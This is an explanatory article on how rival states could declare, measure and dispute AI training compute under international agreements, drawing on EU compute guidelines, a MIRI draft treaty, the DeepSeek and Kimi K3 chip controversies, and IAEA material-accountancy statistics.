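# How rivals settle disputed counts and compliance claims in AI agreements

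## What rivals would declare, and what they have agreed so far

Researchers who propose international limits on artificial intelligence usually want each state to tell the others how much computing it has used to build its AI systems, how many specialised chips it owns, and where it keeps its finished models. The others would then have to decide whether to believe it. No such agreement binds the United States and China, which make the world's most powerful models, so there has not yet been a dispute under one. An invented case shows what a dispute would look like.

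Suppose two countries have agreed on a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for building any single model. One declares that it has used 8 × 10²⁴. The other concludes from satellite pictures of the data centre and an estimate of its electricity use that about 20,000 chips worked there for 18 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, that comes to about 1.24 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter over the ceiling. Both may sincerely believe their figures, but the first will not open its computer logs, because they would show how it builds its models, and the second will not explain its estimate in full, because that would show what its satellites can see.

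The computation in this example is a training run, which sets or changes a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a state that stays under the ceiling at home could still get a stronger model by copying or stealing one. An agreement would therefore need declarations about weights as well as training runs. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that their size may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect than it is for smaller files.

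The size of a run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that AI chips carry out by the trillion. FLOP measure the amount of computation, not the model's ability, so an efficient run below an agreement's limit may produce a better model than a wasteful run above it. They appeal to treaty drafters because the total is roughly the number of chips times their working speed times the duration, and an outsider has some hope of estimating each of those. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a state must declare a run, or above which the agreement forbids it, and an agreement could have one of each.

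A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or has done. A state can check a declaration without asking permission by using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. These can detect some AI facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) as the size of facility that outsiders can detect. That figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but not how small a site would have to be to escape notice, or how well an owner could hide a large one.

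### Monitoring, verification and dispute resolution

Monitoring, verification and dispute resolution need different tools, but people who discuss AI treaties often treat them as one activity. Monitoring means collecting facts, such as the satellite pictures and the power estimate in the example. Verification means judging whether those facts fit the declaration. Dispute resolution is whatever the parties do once their judgements differ.

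Nuclear safeguards use the first two. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, tracks declared material through facilities, inspects sites, runs remote surveillance, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Its staff then compare the results with what the state has declared. For AI, the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board argues in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that the comparison needs somebody from outside. The EU, the US and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but the board says this does not replace external checks.

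The third activity has received much less attention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists how to handle violations as a topic for future work. *How to Catch a GPU*, published two years later, still ends its analysis at detection. It does not specify what should follow, or how the US and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Better monitoring does not close that gap by itself. In the invented case, the rival might learn from sharper pictures that the chips ran for 17 days instead of 18, but the pictures could not show whether a week of tests before the main run belongs in the count, or who decides if the two governments disagree about it.

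### What exists in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has made a binding commitment to the other to limit its AI development, so neither has to give the other a declaration. They do have a dialogue, a planned channel for emergencies, and some statements of principle.

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI dangers at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023, and sent delegations to Switzerland the next year. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended the Swiss meeting and said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Even so,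 the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out. When Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, both governments announced the dialogue in writing. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agree closely except in their name for AI. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and the White House said the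 two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text, issued a day later, still used "AI".

The channel is meant for warnings about events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an attack that might look deliberate but isn't. By mid-November it was still not operational, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to sources in a Reuters story cited by VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The governments had also not published a definition of an incident. The investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Even a working channel would depend on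 the other side answering. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023 the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

A more basic difficulty, which would affect declarations at least as much as warnings, is that a government may know too little about its own AI companies. It could then file a false declaration without realising it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Both are far from having them, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No US federal law makes AI developers report safety incidents or dangerous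 capabilities to the government, and the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but spreads oversight across several agencies, some of which lack the technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private institutes with no authority to demand access to a company's strongest models.

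The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more guarded. It spoke of preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

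The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reported that Trump has said Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Few observers expect such meetings to produce a limit on AI soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Companies have made promises of their own. Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In it, the signers say they "believe" that each company "should" adopt several layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements for the US government argues that a lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could ever show that a signer had broken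 a promise worded that way. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The accord leaves it to others to make its controls verifiable and enforceable, and it doesn't cover Chinese developers.

### Whether either side could check the other

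David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thinks a limit would be a mistake because nobody could verify it. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September 2026, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War, when in his view the US could check what the Soviet Union did, and added that China had already rejected slowing down. If he is right, an American promise to stop at some threshold would hold back only the Americans. Sacks does not object to talks themselves. In May he told Fox Business that exploratory conversations were worthwhile, though he expected limited results (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

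The most direct reply from both sides of the rivalry came on 24 November, when the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between the two countries and argue that verification could let them agree on more, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word. They say a broad goal must first become a concrete claim that someone can check, then discuss three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The UN board's list of methods gives an idea of the range, from audits by official bodies and protection for whistleblowers to records that are hard to falsify and hardware that attests to what a developer has done. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements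 both countries accept will take more research and testing.

The wording of a pledge affects whether it can be enforced. In 2015 the US and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The two sides could at least measure a FLOP count.

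The published research is more hopeful than Sacks on the technical question. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need major investment. It predicts that governments could verify rules on what happens inside data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. The researcher Mauricio Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that certain preparations would reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could let one country run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to the other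 without handing over the data.

However, "within a few years" and "with certain preparations" are substantial concessions to Sacks. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review of the technical work from 1 December whose author disclaims expertise, says the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites, and the new tools would later allow them to restart. If that is right, Sacks's objection is strong against a limit like the one in the invented case, where large data centres keep running and the parties argue about how much work they did. It is much weaker against a shutdown, which is easier to observe but costs far more.

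*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections could stop verification before any technical limit does, and Kimmel finds China hesitant to offer the openness on which traditional arms control depends. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if each side has "sufficient confidence" that the other is also under constraint. Rivals would have to negotiate how much confidence is sufficient.

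The fullest published attempt to write such a pact is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until work on it can proceed without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training through FLOP thresholds and ban dangerous research, while people could still use today's safe applications. The parties would track AI chips to check compliance with the training limits. Scher and colleagues make verification central because they assume that the parties do not trust each other. The draft, which no state has signed, also includes a procedure for complaints.

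## Why two honest counts of a training run can differ

When two governments give different totals for the same training run, they may disagree about a measurement, the counting rule (the agreed rule for what to count and how to score each item), or whether one of them has hidden something.

In a dispute over measurement, both sides apply the same rule but get different numbers, usually because one has to estimate something that the other can measure on its own machines. Better data, such as a log of how hard the chips worked, can settle it. In a dispute over the counting rule, the two sides agree on the facts but not on what belongs in the total, as when Moscow argued that a limit on conventional forces in Europe did not cover its naval infantry. More data would not help, so someone needs the authority to interpret or change the rule. In a dispute over concealment, one side suspects that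 the other's declaration leaves out a data centre, a batch of chips or an entire run. Measuring the declared site more precisely would not reveal the omission, so the accuser needs evidence from elsewhere, through inspections, intelligence or insiders.

### Counting from the model and counting from the chips

A developer can count operations from the design of its model. During training, each token (a word or part of a word) requires about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, a multiplication and an addition. It requires about four more per parameter on the way back, when the software calculates how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, give this formula for large "dense" models,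 which use every parameter to process every token.

The Commission also accepts the outsider's method of multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. It calculates working speed as the chips' peak speed multiplied by their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The developer multiplies 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) and declares 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the agreement forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the web version of the MIRI draft treaty does (If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*), the run is legal because it is 16% below the limit.

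A rival state cannot see the parameters or the tokens, but with good intelligence it can learn that 2,048 H100 chips worked in a building for 14 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, so at full speed they would have performed 2.45 × 10²⁴ operations. No large cluster runs at full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the rival assumes 35% utilisation, it gets 8.6 × 10²³, within about 2% of the declaration. Its estimate crosses the limit at 40.8%, so if it assumes 45%, it gets 1.1 × 10²⁴ and has grounds to allege a violation.

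The developer knows its utilisation from its logs, while the rival has to assume a figure. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, as do Scher and colleagues in estimating the cost of training runs. This is a round figure for illustration, not a measurement, but a rival that used it would conclude that the developer had exceeded the limit by nearly a quarter. Even at 40% utilisation, counting a fifteenth day would raise the estimate from 9.8 × 10²³ to 1.05 × 10²⁴, which is also over the limit.

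A state could reduce this uncertainty by declaring parameters, tokens and chip-hours together. The rival could then check them against each other. The declared operations would imply a believable 34% utilisation. If the developer had used 4 trillion tokens on the same chips in the same two weeks, utilisation would have been 69%, far above any figure assumed here. The check only works if the chip-hours are right. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also see a need for standard methods and find that complex model designs make estimates harder.

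### How much error to allow

The Commission lets companies use any estimation method, as long as the result is "in the providers' best judgement" accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because companies may have to estimate the total before training has finished.

With a 30% margin, a declaration of 8.4 × 10²³ is compatible with a true total of up to 1.09 × 10²⁴. That would cover almost all the disputed totals in the example, including most of those above the limit.

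The EU can tolerate a 30% margin of error because its main threshold does not forbid anything. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports, and the company can contest the classification. Under a ban, the same margin would let a state honestly declare that a run was legal when it was over the limit. To keep actual totals under 10²⁴ FLOP, negotiators would have to cap declared totals at about 7.7 × 10²³. The articles of the MIRI draft that define and limit training contain no margin, although they require states to report an estimated total before a run begins.

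Existing disclosure practices are even less precise. Under the criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers reveal about their models, a company only has to report its hardware hours to one significant figure. The 688,128 chip-hours in the example would become 700,000, which is harmless. But a true figure of 149,000 would become 100,000, and a rival using the rounded figure would miss about a third of the run.

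### What a counting rule has to settle

The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. It bans "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP" (1e24 means 10²⁴). Post-training is any training after the initial, large-scale stage, which is called pre-training. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and include the training code, but they may do smaller runs freely. The draft describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

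The Commission uses two definitions of training compute in one document. For most purposes, it counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The count for the same run therefore differs between the two texts, and sometimes between the Commission's own two definitions.

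**Number format.** Chips do arithmetic much faster with fewer digits of precision. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that an H100 manages about 990 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format but only about 67 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose cores. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The MIRI draft takes the number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, "whichever is higher".

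For 8-bit training the two rules should agree, since the plain number of operations is the higher figure. For 32-bit training they don't, and the draft doesn't define "equivalent". One 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones if the term refers to the number of bits, but as about 15 if it refers to the time an H100 would need. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, so the practical risk is in measurement. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so an outsider who assumed the wrong format could miscount by a factor of two.

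Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. If they do this for the whole model, each token in effect passes through it an extra time, which raises the work for each token from about six operations per parameter to eight. The 70-billion-parameter run would then take 1.12 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission tells companies that they need not count this extra work. The MIRI draft bases FLOP on "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that they should. The same run would therefore be legal under one rule and apparently illegal under the other, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

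Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come after pre-training and change the parameters, so the MIRI draft counts them as post-training, which has a limit of 10²³ FLOP rather than 10²⁴. The draft leaves unclear whether several such runs on one model should be added up. A developer could follow the run of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP with two post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. No single run would exceed its limit, but the model would have received a total of 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their restriction as a limit on total training FLOP, which suggests adding the runs up, but the article refers to "any training run". The draft also treats all further training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training, so a state could gain a tenfold higher limit by arguing that its model was new.

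Reinforcement learning causes a further problem because the model spends much of the computation attempting tasks before the software adjusts its parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 51 million temporary virtual machines for this stage of its Kimi K3 model, codepointer reports. Under the Commission's narrower definition, a company could argue that the attempts did not directly contribute to an update. The broader definition would include them, though it leaves out the computation used to train separate models that score the attempts.

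Two honest counts can differ in how they treat failed and exploratory runs. The Commission leaves out research whose only benefit is what people learned from it. Under the MIRI draft, a failed run that changed a model's parameters is a separate training run, but no rule adds its compute to the total for the run that replaced it. An outsider who watches a data centre sees all of this work and may not be able to tell the runs apart.

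The amount of computing used by failed and preliminary runs varies widely, judging from two small academic projects that published figures. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating moving surfaces, reports experiments that took about 284 chip-hours of training, but the whole project used more than 2,900, including early designs, tuning and failures. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) lists 309 training attempts totaling 17,506 chip-hours, about 10% of which went to runs that crashed or failed. The paper cautions, however, that a "finished" label in its records shows only that the logging software shut down cleanly, not that the run achieved its goal. Neither project is a guide to the share at a big AI company, but they show that "failed" can be hard to define even for people counting their own work, and that a project's total can be ten times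 the total for its reported runs.

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If that text is not public, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any text the developer discarded. Suppose that a tenth of the training text in the example, 200 billion tokens, is synthetic and that the developer kept one in ten of the tokens it generated. Generating all 2 trillion tokens with a model of the same size takes about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, which again brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁴. Under the MIRI definition, the generation probably does not count, because it changes no parameters. A developer could also lower its count under the Commission's rule by publishing the synthetic text.

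**Work divided between sites or firms.** A training run that uses chips in two buildings is still one run under both the Commission's text and the MIRI draft, although each building's inspectors would see only part of it. Separate runs that are later merged are harder to count. Two companies could each train a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and then combine the models by averaging their weights. The Commission would add the two figures. The MIRI draft's definitions do not mention merging, so a lawyer could argue either that it is a way of optimising parameters or that it is not training at all.

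If one company adapts another's model, the EU also has to decide who is responsible. The second company generally takes on a developer's duties if its changes used more than a third as much computation as the original training, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A treaty would have to settle the same question when the two companies are in different countries.

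### DeepSeek's numbers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at what seemed a tiny cost. The figure people repeated came from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million, and wrote that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

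DeepSeek later reported separately, in the journal *Nature*, that training R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. That figure covered only the training it had added to V3. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them in preparatory work.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. That estimate covered the company's whole stock, so it and the 2,048 figure could both be true, though many readers took it as a refutation. Most of the argument over whether DeepSeek had "really" spent $6 million was about what to count, so inspecting the cluster would not have ended it.

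DeepSeek's reported figures for V3 are consistent with each other. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives 671 billion parameters for R1, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and V3 has the same design. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reported, the active parameters give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported chip-hours could supply that at 33% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, or at a lower share of their 8-bit peak, since DeepSeek did much of the work in 8 bits. Using all 671 billion parameters instead gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. A treaty would have to specify active parameters, or the counts for mixture-of-experts models would be many times too high. Scher and colleagues, using data from the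 research group Epoch AI, put R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still four times the limit in their draft.

DeepSeek's figures for one training run could be consistent even if it had other chips that it did not mention, and American officials next made claims about such chips. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, which the US did not allow Nvidia to sell to China, and had tried to get round the export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s that it acquired lawfully. The official was alleging concealment but gave neither a number nor public evidence, so outsiders had nothing to compare with DeepSeek's count.

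### The chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 without declaring a count of the training run that rivals could dispute. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters but does not state the chips, training tokens or FLOP used to train it. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the amount of training data as undisclosed.

Outsiders can therefore do only part of the calculation. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 activates 104 billion parameters at a time, about a twenty-seventh of its total. That implies about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP for every trillion tokens. K3 would have passed the MIRI limit after 1.6 trillion tokens, fewer than the much smaller model in the worked example was trained on. Outsiders can only guess how far past the limit it went.

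On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He separately accused the company of copying an American model's abilities. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that Kratsios did not publish his evidence. His reported statement does not include a count of chips. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese government objected and that Moonshot had not responded by October.

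Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had access to around 20,000 Nvidia chips through its investor Alibaba. Bloomberg's sources identified them as H200s, the most capable Hopper chips. Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200s "completely groundless", but Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* pointed out that Alibaba did not deny providing 20,000 Nvidia chips or specify which model they were.

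The type of chip greatly affects how long a run takes. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H200s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. H20s, Hopper chips that Nvidia slowed down for China, have about 15% of the speed and would take nearly ten days. The 20,000 chips also ran the Kimi models for users as well as training them, and nobody has published the split, so even an exact, undisputed chip count would leave the size of the K3 run unknown.

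Later evidence concerned different chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays another Bloomberg report, based on financing documents for 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The documents describe a $64.8 million rental to Moonshot, which disputes their accuracy and denies any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. That is suspicious, but Moonshot signed the alleged deal in August, after it had released K3, so the servers cannot explain how it trained that model. They are relevant to whether Moonshot obtained forbidden chips at all.

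The Thai part of the accusation depends on what the rule covered as well as what Moonshot did. American controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If Moonshot rented the servers in Thailand, it may have done what Kratsios described without breaking the ban on purchases. The US government has since announced a rule to restrict such remote access, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia the same week, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. The new rule clarifies what Chinese companies may rent from now on, but it does not establish which chips trained K3.

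## When a discrepancy is evidence of cheating

Honest counts can differ, so a discrepancy alone does not show that anyone has cheated. Someone has to decide how large a gap must be before it needs explaining, and what would explain it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked on both problems for decades, because the amount of material measured at plants that process uranium and plutonium rarely matches the plants' records exactly.

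### Material unaccounted for

The inspectors' method, material accountancy, resembles a shop's stocktaking. A plant operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out to get a book figure, then measures what is left. The book figure minus the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kg, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If the operator finds 295 kg, the MUF is 5 kg.

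For a store of separate, countable items, the MUF should be zero, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary treats any other figure as a problem to investigate. Plants that handle powders and liquids nearly always show a gap, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the equipment. The likely size of the error is given by its standard deviation, sigma. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of measured gaps fall within one sigma of zero. The IAEA expects a sigma of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel plant and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. The invented plant received 1,000 kg, so one sigma is 5 kg and the missing 5 kg is unremarkable, even though the IAEA reckons that 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

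Inspectors therefore set an alarm threshold. If they set it at 1.645 sigma, measurement error alone will trigger the alarm about 5% of the time when nothing is missing. A thief who took exactly that much, here 8.2 kg, would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The smallest loss that the alarm would detect 95% of the time is twice as large, 3.29 sigma or about 16.5 kg, which is enough for two bombs.

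The problem is worse at larger plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an estimate for Japan's huge Rokkasho reprocessing plant. With a 1% measurement error and one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was 246 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs.

The 5% rates are conventions. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's current glossary gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate. Keeping a 95% chance of detection at that false-alarm rate would raise the smallest loss that can be reliably detected to about 4 sigma. Lyman would rather have more false alarms, as airports do, because missing a real theft could be catastrophic.

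A state that understands this arithmetic can keep truthful books and take an amount of material small enough to pass for measurement error. If it instead falsifies the books so that no gap appears, inspectors will find the theft only by measuring the containers.

### The same arithmetic for computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a counterpart for AI called compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing a country's known clusters did in total and checks how much of it the declared uses explain. If the declared uses explain nearly all of it, those clusters had no capacity left for a large secret run.

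Suppose a country's clusters perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and inspectors can estimate the total with a standard deviation of 2%, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. One secret run at the limit would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 13%. To detect that run reliably, inspectors would need a standard deviation of 0.3%, the accuracy the IAEA expects of a uranium fuel factory.

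These assumptions are generous. The European Commission accepts a 30% error on a single run. About 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and Moonshot alone reportedly had access to 20,000 Nvidia chips. The real national totals would be much larger, and the undetectable amount of compute would grow in proportion if the percentage error stayed the same. National totals therefore cannot settle a dispute about one training run.

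Better measurement would help if the errors were independent. Suppose the 10²⁶ FLOP came from 100 equal sites, each measured to within 2%. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel, and the error on the total would fall to 0.2%. Inspectors could then reliably detect a gap as small as 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to expose a single run at the limit. But if they had assumed the same wrong utilisation at every site, the errors would not cancel, and the error on the total would stay at 2%.

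Inspectors may also misjudge sigma. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) reports that errors in the field can exceed those predicted from the instrument's physics. If inspectors in the computing example believed sigma was 2% when it was 3%, their false-alarm rate would be nearly 14% instead of 5%.

A disagreement over the counting rule can produce a gap that no estimate of sigma accounts for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because it did not count recalculated results. The gap is five times the MIRI limit, although the operator did not hide anything.

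### Checking a sample of chips

Chips are easier to account for than operations because inspectors can count them one by one, and they don't need to see them all. If 1% of the entries in a large register are false, a random check of 300 entries will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The IAEA's formula for sample sizes gives the same answer for a register of 100,000 chips, and a register of a million would need no more checks.

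Detecting smaller-scale cheating takes a much larger sample. In a register of a million chips, 0.1% is 1,000 chips, and 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Checking 300 entries would give only a 26% chance of finding at least one of those chips, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, because the owner has put a dummy in the rack or borrowed a chip from another site, the chance of detection in the original example drops from 95% to 78%. The IAEA guards against borrowing by inspecting several plants at nearly the same time.

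No sample will include a chip that the owner never registered. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an older form of nuclear safeguards, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under those safeguards.

### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose 5% of declarations are dishonest, and a test flags 90% of the dishonest ones but also 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 declarations, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dishonest ones and about 48 of the 950 honest ones. If a state's declaration is flagged, the chance that the state has cheated is therefore about 49%.

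A stricter threshold would make an alarm more convincing but miss more cheats. If inspectors used the same measurements and cut false alarms to 1%, the chance of guilt after an alarm would rise from 49% to about 79%, but the test would catch only 73% of cheats instead of 90%. A second test with the original error rates would strengthen the evidence more. If both tests raised an alarm, the chance of guilt would be about 94%, provided their errors were independent. Repeating an estimate with the same mistaken assumption would add almost no evidence.

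The result also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand, and rivals will not agree on that. A government that put the chance of cheating at 50% would be about 95% sure after the first alarm, while one that started at 1% would be only 15% sure. The two governments could accept the same measurement and error rates and still draw opposite conclusions.

The IAEA treats a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Its 2001 glossary allows for an innocent explanation, and the agency may determine that material is unaccountably missing only if nobody can find one. A discrepancy involving enough material for a bomb and a refusal to let inspectors in both count as possible "anomalies".

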